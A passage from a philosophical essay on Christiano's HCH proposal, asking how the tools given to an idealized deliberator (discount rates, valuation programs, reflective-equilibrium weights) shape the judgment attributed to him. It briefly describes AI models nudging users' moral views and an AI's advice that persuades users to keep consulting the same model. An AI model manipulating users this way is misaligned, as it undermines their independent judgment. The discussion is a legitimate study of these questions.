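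The way people broke the axiom did change. Before the arguments, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, in which people gamble when they could have a sure thing and play safe when they can't. Afterwards, 50 people followed Allais's pattern and 11 followed the reverse. No one in the experiment had defended the reverse pattern, and people who had chosen it were fairly ready to call it a mistake. So the arguments separated considered choices from careless ones but didn't produce agreement on the axiom.

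In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people regard their own violations of axioms as mistakes. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, a set of rules explained with coloured circles. The rules included six standard axioms and, as a control, the reverse of each. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose between lotteries that the experimenters had picked because people tend to break the axioms on them. Anyone whose choices conflicted with a rule they had selected saw the two side by side and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

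In the laboratory, 83% selected independence and only 14% its reverse. Yet 75% of those who selected independence went on to break it at least once. Across all six axioms, people changed their lottery choices to fit in 47% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 13%, which Nielsen and Rehbeck took as a sign that violations are often mistakes. The results for independence are less clear. They also ran an online version with 500 people that concentrated on this axiom:

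| Rule selected and broken | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Changed choices, still in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Reverse of independence, laboratory | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Online, people who had selected the reversed rule changed their choices to obey it exactly as often as people who had selected the real one. Some of them were evidently matching their choices to whatever rule was on the screen. People with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices in 36% of conflicts with independence and dropped the axiom in 17%. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%.

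Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found that people revised towards the real axiom more than towards its reverse for only two axioms, transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C) and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (if you would pick A from a menu of A, B and C, you should also pick it from A and B). The second is a different rule from independence, despite the similar name. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues found no such difference for independence. They suggest that people may fail to see why their choices break the more complicated axioms, even after an explanation.

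In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the absurd reversed rules had made the standard axioms look better than they were, so they left those rules out. They also let 237 people revise all their choices, whether or not these conflicted with an axiom. One of their four axioms, branch independence, covers the step Savage took. Under this axiom, if two lotteries share a payoff with the same probability, swapping it for another shared payoff shouldn't change which lottery you prefer. Only 40% wanted choices made for them according to this axiom, compared with 82% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Across the four axioms, about 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that people kept the choice and rejected the axiom, and the rest were mistakes.

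The evidence for independence is therefore mixed at best, and a designer who built it into HCH, expecting everyone to welcome the correction, would be wrong about many people. But the number of people who accept the axiom doesn't determine whether one person's revision is his own. Savage could explain his new preference and apply the same reasoning to other gambles, whereas an online participant who would have followed the reversed rule just as readily has adopted the preference of whoever wrote the rule.

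A tree of Hughs can test for this as it does for one-sided arguments about the wall, by showing the axiom to one copy and its reverse to another. If Hugh follows whichever rule he sees, the tree should report that he has no settled view about certainty, instead of a tidy set of preferences. It should also let a copy leave the conflict unresolved, as people did in nearly half the laboratory cases.

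### A theorem that leaves the choice open

The Allais case can also be described as a choice for Hugh rather than a correction to his judgment. Independence, the preference for Gamble 1 and the preference for Gamble 4 can't all be right, so he has to give up at least one, and that could be independence. Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, has many results of this kind.

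Suppose a number measures how good each life is, and anything above zero is worth living. In world A, 1,000 people live at level 100. In world B, the same 1,000 people live at 101, and there are another 99,000 people at level 1. In world C, 100,000 people all live at level 3. Four principles seem plausible:

- It's an improvement to make everyone better off and add people whose lives are worth living. So B is better than A.
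- If two populations are the same size, the one with the higher total and complete equality is better. B has a total of 200,000 and C has 300,000, so C is better than B.
- "Better than" is transitive. So C is better than A.
- A crowd of people with lives barely worth living is never better than a smaller population with wonderful lives. So C is not better than A.

This argument derives from Derek Parfit, who called the claim that C is better "the Repugnant Conclusion". The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems that reach a similar impasse from weaker assumptions. His 2011 version shows that no ranking of populations satisfies five conditions. One requires only that a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other. Another requires, roughly, that for some number of miserable lives, adding them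 is never better than adding lives worth living, however many of the latter are added.

A machine can check such a proof, so Hugh can accept the result without reading every line. But the proof doesn't show which principle he should drop. There are sixteen ways to accept or reject the four principles above, and the proof rules out only accepting all four. Among philosophers, Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, while Larry Temkin has questioned whether "better than" is transitive.

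Others hold that a life adds value only above some critical level. If that level is 5, we subtract 5 from each life before adding up. A then scores 95,000, B scores −300,000 and C scores −200,000, so A ranks first, ahead of the crowd. But adding ten people at level 1 now scores −40, while adding one person at −10 scores only −15. The theory therefore ranks adding one miserable person above adding ten people whose lives are worth living, which violates the condition about miserable lives. Cindy, who moved from average to total well-being to escape an ugly implication, might have kept looking for a formula with none. She would learn from Arrhenius's theorem that no such formula exists, but she would still have to decide which implication to accept.

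### A score for how much of the starting judgment survives

Philosophers call the usual way of settling such conflicts reflective equilibrium. In *Reflective equilibrium*, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe it as starting with your initial views, trying to systematize them in a theory, and adjusting the views and the theory to each other until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes judgments as views the person actually holds and principles as candidates for representing them. An axiom is therefore as open to revision as the judgments are.

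Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. It contains a fixed pool of sentences and their negations. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and a theory is a set of principles together with everything the principles imply. Each pairing of commitments and theory gets a score:

Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness

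The three weights add up to 1. Each component is 1 minus the square of a fraction:

- For account, it is the fraction of sentences on which the commitments and the theory disagree.
- For systematicity, it is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies, so a single principle gets full marks.
- For faithfulness, it is the fraction of sentences on which the person has abandoned an initial commitment.

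(The full model also has a smaller penalty where the theory implies something on which the person has no view, but it plays no part in the example below.)

Suppose Hugh has judged that towns 1, 2 and 3 should build flood walls and that town 4 should not. Somebody proposes the principle "build whenever a wall prevents at least 50 home floodings", which implies a wall in all four towns. The principle and the four verdicts make up a pool of five sentences. Hugh could accept the principle and change his mind about town 4. He could accept the principle but keep his verdict on town 4 as an unexplained exception. Or he could reject the principle and list his four verdicts as his theory.

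| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Weights 0.10, 0.55, 0.35 | Weights 0.48, 0.04, 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | **0.996** | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| Hold out | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.986 | **0.996** | 0.981 |
| List | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.802 | 0.802 | **0.986** |

The weights appear in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness. The first set is the model's standard setting, and under it Hugh changes his verdict. If we swap the weights for account and faithfulness, he keeps his verdict. If systematicity has almost no weight, he drops the principle. He starts with the same opinions each time, so whoever sets the default weights can decide whether town 4 gets a wall.

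The faithfulness weight and score make precise how much of the starting human judgment survives. The weight sets the penalty for abandoning an initial view, and the score measures how much Hugh in fact abandoned. Even at the low standard weight, he keeps three verdicts out of four. At a weight of zero, nothing in the score connects the result to Hugh. Any single principle gets a perfect score if he believes it and everything it implies, and so does the verdict that town 1 should have no wall, held on its own. His initial views would then matter only as the starting point of the search. A high weight has a drawback too, because it protects his prejudices as firmly as his convictions.

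The search alternates between choosing the best theory for the current commitments and choosing the best commitments for that theory. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, a summary by Betz's research group, DebateLab@KIT, reports that this process always reaches a fixed point. As with Christiano's J = R[J], the result need not be good or unique. In their simulations, Beisbart and colleagues found that mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments, as defenders of the method had hoped.

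Later simulations tested whether different people reach the same equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a separate model in which every individual is sure to reach an equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how individuals deliberate, a community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria. Andreas Freivogel found that the model by Beisbart and colleagues increases agreement but doesn't lead everyone to a single outcome either. These results are mildly encouraging for HCH, because if a method always took Hugh and Anna to the same position, there would be little reason to call the result Hugh's. They would be disappointing if the aim were to find one correct morality.

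### What the formal language leaves out

A critic can reply that before Hugh weighs an axiom or drops a principle, somebody has already chosen the terms in which he can state his views, and that this choice may have determined what he concludes.

The critic can point to the Allais gambles. In the standard formalism, a lottery is only a list of prizes and probabilities, so an 11% chance of entering a draw that pays $2,500,000 with probability 10/11 is the same lottery as a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Mongin observes that this "forces identifications that agents may not be able or willing to make". Hugh might care that in the first version he can get into the draw and still lose, but he can't express that in a formalism that treats both versions as one lottery.

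The formalism also treats every $0 alike, though getting nothing may be much worse after turning down a guaranteed fortune. Suppose we give that outcome a value of −2 and set *v* at 1.2. Gamble 2 is then worth 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, which is less than the 1 for Gamble 1. Gamble 4 is worth 0.12, and Gamble 3 only 0.11. Both of Savage's original choices now fit expected utility, so he had no error to correct. But if Hugh may split outcomes as finely as he likes, he can make any choice fit, and the axiom will never give him a reason to reconsider. Someone therefore has to judge whether regret makes two outcomes different in a way that matters.

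Population ethics has the same difficulty, because the four principles describe each life by a single number. If Hugh thinks it matters whether the people in world B are the same people as in world A, or whether their language and customs survive, he may want to reject that description before he rejects any of the principles.

In the model of reflective equilibrium, the pool of sentences can matter more than the weights. Suppose town 4 is the only one of the four with a marsh, and we add to Hugh's pool the principle "build whenever a wall prevents at least 50 home floodings and doesn't destroy a marsh". This principle implies all of Hugh's original verdicts, so it scores 1 for account, systematicity and faithfulness, and it wins under every set of weights in the table. Without it, Hugh could only give up his verdict on town 4, leave that verdict unexplained or do without a principle.

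The critic is right that no score or proof would have produced that sentence. But the conflict over town 4 gave Hugh a reason to ask what was different about the town, and a copy who asked could have written the sentence himself. That is possible only if the deliberators can add sentences to the pool. If the software accepts only verdicts and weights, Hugh can answer every question it contains without ever mentioning the marsh.

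## Who chooses the tools, and by what standard

Whoever writes such software also sets its defaults, and a single default can settle a question of value. Suppose the marsh is slowly gathering silt. If the town leaves it alone, in 200 years it will be high enough to shelter the harbour from storms, a benefit that a copy of Hugh puts at 1,000 units. He asks an economic model what this is worth today. The model discounts future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive. At the default rate of 3% a year, the benefit is worth 1,000 ÷ 1.03²⁰⁰, or about 2.7 units. At 1% it is worth about 137. If keeping the marsh costs the town 50 units now, it isn't worth keeping at the default rate, but it is at any rate below about 1.5%.

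Hugh supplied the benefit, the date and the cost, and his copies can check the arithmetic by hand. But the fifty-fold difference comes from the person who typed in the default. The second premise, that content comes from whoever chose the tool, seems right here.

Economists usually build a discount rate from three numbers: impatience (a discount on later benefits just for being later), the growth of incomes, and how much less an extra unit of income matters to someone richer. The rate is the first number plus the product of the other two. Two modellers who both expect growth of 2% a year can still get very different rates. One adds 1% for impatience and assumes that a person who is 1% richer benefits 1% less from an extra unit, so the rate is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3%. The other adds nothing for impatience and assumes half that loss, so the rate is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1%. Data can support or undermine the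 growth forecast, but the other two numbers are judgments about how much future people and richer people should count. A copy who sees only "3%" can't tell how much of it comes from the forecast and how much from those judgments.

A tree can find settings like this by changing each one in turn and rerunning the model, which takes thirty extra runs for thirty settings. Some settings matter only in combination, and testing every combination of a high and a low value for all thirty takes more than a billion runs, which is feasible for a tree but not for the town. Copies of Hugh then have to judge only the settings that change the verdict.

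This works only for choices that the author turned into settings. The model assumes that benefits shrink by the same percentage every year, and users may have no way to change that. The choice of units can also hide a judgment. Suppose ten riverside houses are worth $800,000 each and thirty houses further along are worth $150,000 each. A program that picks the wall that prevents the most dollar damage will protect the ten, because they are worth $8 million in total and the thirty are worth $4.5 million. The program then counts one rich household for more than five poor ones, even though nobody entered that as a setting.

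### Choosing tools because they are reliable

The natural reason to prefer one tool to another is that it makes fewer mistakes. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that this reason is hard to give where values are concerned. Someone who wants to know the time might change their watch's battery or have the watch cleaned before looking at it. These improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, then, in words that Sobel quotes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and a new battery couldn't make the watch more accurate.

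Enoch asks why anyone who holds a full-information theory, or one like it, should care about the improvements. HCH with tools faces a version of this question. If somebody picks a program for Hugh because it is reliable about how much marshes matter, they assume that marshes matter to some definite degree, regardless of what Hugh would conclude. HCH would then track the answer rather than define it. If there is no such degree, no program can be more reliable about it than another, and the choice of program needs a different justification.

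Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, traces the distinction to Plato's *Euthyphro* and argues against theories on which people's emotional responses make an action right or wrong. Chinese soldiers killed almost all the members of a Tibetan monastery, and a surviving monk grieved for the stain on the soldiers' souls. Someone else might feel fury at the same killings, and neither emotion is mistaken, so Koons doubts that any one emotion could make the killings wrong. This particular argument doesn't apply to HCH, because HCH outputs an answer with reasons behind it. Koons finds theories built on judgments less worrying, since people can more easily criticise a judgment than an emotion as irrational.

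Enoch considered other reasons for idealizing that one might also give for choosing tools. A designer could choose the tools that give plausible answers, but many different toolboxes would pass that test, and the result would depend on the designer's own opinion of what is plausible. Or the designer could point out that people already seek better information when they are unsure what to want. Enoch replied that they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is a truth about value for the information to reveal.

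Enoch conceded that his argument does no harm to a theory that treats ordinary thinking about value as confused and offers a replacement that keeps the useful parts. This is probably the best defense of HCH. Christiano offered HCH as the most precise specification of enlightened judgment he knew of, and such a specification could be a replacement for a vaguer idea. But even if this justifies idealizing, it doesn't settle whether the discount rate should be 1% or 3%.

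### Accuracy as a reason

Sobel's defence of idealization gives a more specific reason. If a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for the real option, then Hugh has grounds to prefer tools that show him accurately what his options would be like. To choose such a tool, he needs a fact about the option, but no prior view about how good the option is.

Sobel also denied that philosophers appeal to full information to get the answers they already wanted, since critics had long complained that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, and so the appeal would be useless to anyone seeking a particular answer. He also rejected Enoch's claim that people who tie value to desire should start from desires as they are. When travellers ask locals where to eat, they don't feel that the appetite they form on hearing the answer is someone else's.

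This gives a usable rule that whoever chooses the tools should pick those that make Hugh's picture more accurate, and should do so before finding out which option they will favour. A flood model tested on sixty years of records passes. A film of a flooded kitchen may pass, if it's typical. The discount rate mostly fails, because only the part that reflects economic growth describes anything. Even if Hugh knew exactly what the harbour would look like in 200 years, he couldn't work out from that how much to care about a benefit that arrives so late. Sobel's reason therefore justifies tools that supply facts, but not the most troublesome settings.

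Marko Jurjako answered Enoch with a comparison to colour. A ripe tomato looks nearly black under some street lamps, but people still call it red because it looks red to ordinary observers in daylight. They can do this even if colour is nothing more than how things look to observers. On this view, the fact that people can sometimes get the colour wrong is enough to justify ideal conditions, and talk about value may likewise assume only that people can make mistakes. Jurjako also defended the option of a replacement theory that Enoch had left open.

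The comparison helps up to a point. Painters, drivers and greengrocers have all settled on daylight as their standard, and their eyes work in much the same way. Hugh and Anna have no agreed conditions for judging marshes. If one thinks best alone with figures and the other while walking beside the water, the analogy gives them different standards.

Sobel's answer didn't satisfy Enoch. His reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, returned to the fact that these philosophers rarely let all of a person's actual responses determine what is valuable, and privilege some of them instead. He had already demanded a reason for this kind of selection from philosophers who never mention ideal conditions and simply count some of a person's actual desires more than others. Accuracy is a good reason, but it covers little beyond cases like the flood forecast.

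The philosopher Crispin Wright, writing about concepts that depend on human responses, added the condition that the ideal circumstances can't be described as "whatever it takes" to get the answer right. Otherwise, anything at all would depend on human responses. For example, it is trivially true that the temperature outside is whatever Hugh would believe it to be, given whatever instruments he needs to get it right. "Hugh's judgment is what he would conclude with good tools" has the same defect unless somebody can explain "good" without mentioning the right conclusion. Christiano's definition does reasonably well here, because it specifies a few days, a gigabyte and an oracle, but his phrase "the normal tools" names only kinds of activity. Programming is one of them, and somebody could write a program for either discount rate.

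### Where a standard could come from

In his essay on idealized values, the source of Alfred and his robot puppy, Carlsmith asks which improvements should count. He considers three possible sources for a standard: the world, independent of what the person thinks; the person's current attitudes; and the attitudes they would have after idealization. The same question can be asked about tools.

The most the world can supply is information. Someone who knew every fact, and who believed in no values independent of people, would have nothing more to learn before deciding. Carlsmith finds this appealing. But knowing all the facts doesn't resolve a conflict between two things Hugh values for their own sake, so a designer has to add something, perhaps a calm hour for the decision or a vote by a panel of Hughs with different outlooks. If 60% of the panel would build the flood wall, it gets built under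 a simple majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule. No fact about rivers or herons favours either rule, and it isn't obvious why calm would be a better state than distress for thinking about flooded families.

He also doubts that a creature stays in charge once it is given enough information. The owner of a sick old dog would learn little by asking what the dog would want if it knew everything, because almost all of the answer would come from the added knowledge. Hugh starts with far more than a dog does, but the example of the four-year-old with the economic model raised the same worry, and it grows with every tool that takes over some of Hugh's thinking.

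Suppose instead that Hugh picks the tools he trusts now, without using an outsider's standard. He may not have a single standard of his own. If he half trusts cost-benefit software and half trusts long talks with the neighbours, he can't use his preferred method to choose between them, because he hasn't settled which method he prefers. He may also be mistaken about a tool. If he picks the software and then learns that following its advice would mean draining every marsh in the county, he will probably take this as a reason to doubt the software. A rule that makes his present trust final would forbid that. He would have to judge all his other opinions by his opinions about method, which he could never question. Some people would also sincerely choose a tool that kept them from ever learning anything unwelcome.

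Carlsmith's most awkward case is a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do this to him considers the change brainwashing, though he would call it an insight after reading the book. He already knows what he would think afterwards, but that doesn't help him decide whether to read it. Hugh faces the same problem with an AI model that reliably wins him over to one view of wildlife.

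The persuasion experiments suggested checking whether opposite instructions would have convinced him of the opposite. That check doesn't catch the novel, because the novel may work in only one direction. It also rules out some attachments that few people would want to disown, such as love of a home town, because someone who grew up in another town would have come to love that one.

That leaves the tools Hugh would choose if he were idealized, but his choice depends on which tools he is idealized with. We could specify the ones he would then endorse, but far too many tools pass that test. Suppose the town can spend 50 units either on keeping the marsh, which yields 1,000 units in 200 years, or on mending a bridge, which yields 60 units next year. One advisory program discounts future value at 3% a year, so it values the marsh at 2.7 units and the bridge at 58, and picks the bridge. Another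 discounts at 1%, so it values the marsh at 137 and the bridge at 59, and picks the marsh. If the town then uses each program to decide which of the two to use in future, each recommends itself, because switching would waste about 56 units by the 3% program's figures and about 77 by the 1% program's.

Yudkowsky (2016) calls a feature like this discount rate a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom". A self-modifying AI could have different settings for it, and would choose to keep whichever one it had. More intelligence doesn't change this, because a smarter program with a 3% rate still uses that rate to evaluate a proposal to change it.

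Koons mentions an argument by the philosopher H. Lillehammer that anyone who ties value to people's responses has to explain why responses in certain circumstances carry special authority. If it's simply a fact that those circumstances are better, the theory depends on an independent standard that it was supposed to do without. If they are better because people would favour them in suitable circumstances, the explanation is either circular or never ends.

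Someone can settle the choice by setting an arbitrary limit. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years, with ten more to check every step, and then wonders why not a hundred copies and a billion years. He compares this to a contest to name the largest number. Christiano's limits of a few days and one gigabyte are also arbitrary, but they restrict the process less than one might expect, because a copy who runs out of time can put his notes into a question for another copy.

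The choice of tools would matter much less if every sensible toolbox led to the same answers. Carlsmith takes that hope seriously, and Hugh can test it by running the tree on the same question several times with different tools. The runs will probably agree on the flood forecast, but they may not agree on the worth of the marsh. The simulated communities rarely settled on a few shared equilibria, which is mildly discouraging, though they were groups of different people, not one person with different software. Partial agreement would still be useful. If nine out of ten toolboxes lead to the answer that the marsh should be spared, Hugh should think hard before he drains it, but he should also ask who chose the ten toolboxes.

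### Hugh as his own toolmaker

Christiano mostly leaves the choice of tools to Hugh. In *implementing our considered judgment*, he has the person ask the oracle J for the best methods before tackling a problem, and then ask what is wrong with them. Christiano thinks asking such questions is a large part of what separates an adult from the four-year-old, who would never think to ask how to approach political economy.

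An earlier proposal, *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano 2012), went further. It tries to give an AI a goal by exactly defining a process that would work out what the goal should be. ("Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for this approach.) The definition starts with an emulation of one person, a mathematical description of a brain detailed enough to determine what that person would do. It puts the emulated person in front of a computer with no limits on speed or memory. They can take as long as they like, then output a number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. They might, for example, simulate the AI, see what it does to the world and score the result. The AI only has to reason about what the number would be, without anyone running the process, much as people reason about the result of a calculation they haven't done.

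The person in this proposal receives no discount rate and has to make any models, libraries or colleagues they want. Christiano said the proposal wasn't an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when a machine pursues it without caveats.

One reader soon objected that the job is too big for a lone person, who would have to build emulations of other people, organise them into a society that does useful work, and keep everyone's values, including their own, from drifting throughout. Another reader expected chaos in the technical sense, where small early differences grow into large ones. The person first designs their own surroundings, which then shape the person who makes the next decision. The reader compared the effect to that of an untested psychedelic drug. Ten early either-or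 choices already allow 1,024 different histories, and nothing in the definition makes them converge.

Unlimited computing power might also tempt someone to begin by simulating a pleasant companion and never get back to the question. A conscientious person, by contrast, would refuse to simulate the whole history of the Earth, even though that might be the easiest way to obtain some colleagues, because the simulation would contain all of history's suffering. One reader raised the possibility that selfishness is part of people's real values. In that case, the emulated people would eventually notice and direct the AI to look after them instead of the people outside.

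Christiano accepted that the person's values might change. As an example, he said that anyone in this position would soon realize they were in a hypothetical situation, and would probably revise their opinion of how much people in hypothetical situations matter. He expected the person to make themselves comfortable early on and create a community to work with.

*Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* raises a different objection, that people can't easily test or debug a design when they don't understand the philosophical reasoning inside it. Designs like Christiano's also seem to need superhuman power before they can solve their philosophical problems, so people might not discover a fault until the system is already that powerful.

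HCH deals with drift better than the 2012 proposal does. Each copy begins as the same Hugh on the same morning and stops after a few days, so no copy spends a thousand years changing in a world he designed. Drift can still pass from copy to copy through their answers. If one copy writes a valuation program, another builds on it, and this continues for a thousand generations of software, the Hugh at the top still starts out unchanged, but the program he uses has a long history. He can ask about that history, but he has no memory of the choices made along the way.

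### More than one place to stop

Suppose Hugh decides to trust whichever valuation program agrees with his considered judgment about the marsh. He has never lived near one, so he relies on the program he trusts to reach that judgment. Program A values the marsh at 300 home floodings and Program B at 20. Two sets of answers satisfy J = R[J]. In one, he trusts A, values the marsh at 300 and turns down a wall that would prevent 200 floodings. In the other, he trusts B, values the marsh at 20 and builds the wall. Hugh has the same temperament and evidence in both, and further reflection of this kind confirms whichever set he starts from, while Brouwer's theorem doesn't determine which one to choose.

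A fixed point can also be plainly bad. Christiano's example in *implementing our considered judgment* is a virus V, an answer that makes anyone who reads it give V as the answer to their own question. If every answer is V, reconsidering changes nothing, so V counts as the person's considered judgment on every subject. Christiano thought this extreme unlikely, partly because a person can answer some questions directly and wouldn't answer them with gibberish. It is easier to imagine a milder version, in which an AI model's advice always ends with a persuasive argument for asking the same model the next question.

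*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* explains why a process of reflection may tend to stop too early. Moral reflection ends when the person no longer feels any urge to revise, so they judge whether it has finished by the values they have ended up with, not the ones they started with. Errors make this worse. Balancing respect for traditional cultures against individual freedom is hard. Dropping one is easier, and a dropped value rarely comes back. If each round of reflection carries a 1% chance of losing a value for good, that value has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rounds and about a 5% chance of surviving three hundred. A later check can catch an ordinary mistake in a long calculation, but a person who has lost a value no longer notices that it is missing.

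Hugh can guard against this by comparing the conclusion with the views he started from, as the faithfulness score does in the model of reflective equilibrium. Christiano suggested scrutinising each step in extreme detail and, if that fails, restricting the tree to questions that don't depend on each other in a circle. Under this restriction, Hugh has to form some opinion of the marsh without either valuation program, perhaps by spending his few days there, and then test the programs against it. This removes the second fixed point. But if he comes back from the marsh with no opinion, it also removes the first, and he has no basis for choosing a program.

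### Choosing by track record

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term consequences of AI, has a plan for picking advisers on questions whose answers nobody can check. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes it in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for the research organisation Forethought. Developers would train a number of superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. The AIs might differ, for example, in how much weight they give to intuitions, or in whether they prefer simple theories or a close fit to the data. The developers would see which approach does best in mathematics, science, forecasting and other fields where answers can be checked, then put philosophical questions to the winner or to a mixture of the best few.

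Choosing tools for their reliability, as the plan does, means accepting the side of Enoch's dilemma on which a right answer exists and a good process finds it. Bentham's Bulldog is comfortable with that, and puts the chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at maybe 60%. His best argument is that people have already carried skill over from questions they could check to questions they can't. Evolution selected for surviving and having children, not for solving puzzles in decision theory. Yet people know, without being able to check, that stars continue to exist after they pass out of sight forever, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished.

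He also considers the view that moral truth depends on what people would want under ideal conditions. He thinks this would make an AI's task easier, since the question of what somebody would want in a given situation has a checkable answer. That is true once somebody has specified the situation, but the dispute about tools is over which situation to specify. We could perfectly predict Hugh with Program A and Hugh with Program B and still not know which to choose.

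A track record may not measure what matters for questions of value. If two AIs both give a 10% chance of a flood this year, they will earn the same forecasting score even if one discounts the future at 1% and the other at 3%, and more forecasts won't reveal that difference. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that morality may need the right starting intuitions, which good reasoning would not supply. A track record can still expose some faults that harm both forecasting and value judgments. For example, people are bad at responding to scale, and an AI that noticed no difference between 2,000 dead birds and 200,000 would probably also forecast badly.

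AI models reflect far more of their makers' choices than an economic model does, and those choices aren't listed on a settings page. Like the chatbot that could make people's moral judgments either stricter or more lenient, AI models can influence users in whichever direction their makers chose. A developer who picks an AI for its mathematical ability also gets whatever else it learned in training.

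Whether skill at checkable work extends to judgment is partly an empirical question. AI can already solve major open problems in mathematics, but judging research is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs, and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's result is weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

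This small test in one field is some evidence that good judgment doesn't come automatically with problem-solving ability, though proposals for safety research aren't moral philosophy. It bears more directly on a second plan that Bentham's Bulldog describes, an "escalating ladder" in which philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and the AIs that do well grade the next generation. This plan requires graders to recognise work better than their own. He thinks people can do this, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit was an excellent philosopher than to be one. If models can't yet tell a strong proposal from a weaker one as well as people can, they aren't ready to take over the grading.

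The TASTE scores also depend on the experts. There is nothing else to check the proposals against, so the experts' judgments have to serve as the right answers, and a model that scored 100% would have acquired those experts' taste. For HCH, this suggests a track record based on agreement with copies of Hugh instead. Hugh could work through forty planning decisions alone, with several days for each, and the tool that best predicted his decisions would be kept. The standard would then be his own, and nobody would need to claim that the tool is right about marshes in general.

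However, Hugh can only give verdicts on cases he can manage without the tool. A benefit of 1,000 ten years from now is worth 744 today at a discount rate of 3% and 905 at 1%. If his forty decisions all concern the next decade, two programs, one using each rate, may predict them about equally well. He could then adopt either program based on its record, even though their valuations of a benefit 200 years from now would differ by a factor of fifty.

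## What remains human in the resulting standard

The town's decision about the harbour will depend partly on which of the two programs Hugh adopts. The third premise, that the content of the answers must come from human reflection, therefore can't mean all of the content, and it needs an account of which human contribution must survive. One way to look for that contribution is to change the person, keep the tools the same, and see what happens to the answers.

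### Swapping the person and the tools

Ten towns each ask the tree whether to give up a marsh for a flood wall. Hugh says yes if the wall would prevent at least 50 home floodings, and Anna says yes if it would prevent at least 300. They have two sets of tools, and for every town Set 2 reports half as many preventable floodings as Set 1.

| Town | Floodings, Set 1 | Floodings, Set 2 | Hugh, Set 1 | Hugh, Set 2 | Anna, Set 1 | Anna, Set 2 |
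|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | no | no | no | no |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | 90 | 45 | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | 160 | 80 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 7 | 240 | 120 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8 | 400 | 200 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 9 | 500 | 250 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 10 | 900 | 450 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

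If we replace Hugh with Anna, five answers change under Set 1 and four under Set 2. If we instead replace Set 1 with Set 2, three of Hugh's answers change and two of Anna's. So these answers depend somewhat more on the person than on the tools.

The result depends on which towns are on the list, so whoever picks them can get almost any score. If every Set 1 figure were between 100 and 299, swapping the tools would change nothing and swapping the person would change all ten answers. If every figure were between 50 and 99, swapping the tools would reverse all of Hugh's answers and none of Anna's.

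Even with a fair list, the count measures dependence, not authorship, so two different cases can produce an identical table. Set 2 might report fewer floodings because a new survey found that somebody had misread the river gauge. Hugh's three changed answers would then be corrections, and he would be glad of them. Or Set 2 might use the same gauge readings as Set 1 but discount each flooding by a little over 3% for every year of delay, which halves the total if the floodings are spread evenly over fifty years. Three towns would then lose their walls because a programmer thinks later floods matter less.

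A low count proves just as little. If both sets used the same discount rate, swapping them wouldn't reveal that the rate matters. Swapping Hugh for Anna changes nothing if both paste the question into the same AI model, but it also changes nothing when they multiply 351 by 5019. To tell a correction from a displacement, someone has to look at why an answer changed and what Hugh contributed to it.

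### Five things Hugh might contribute

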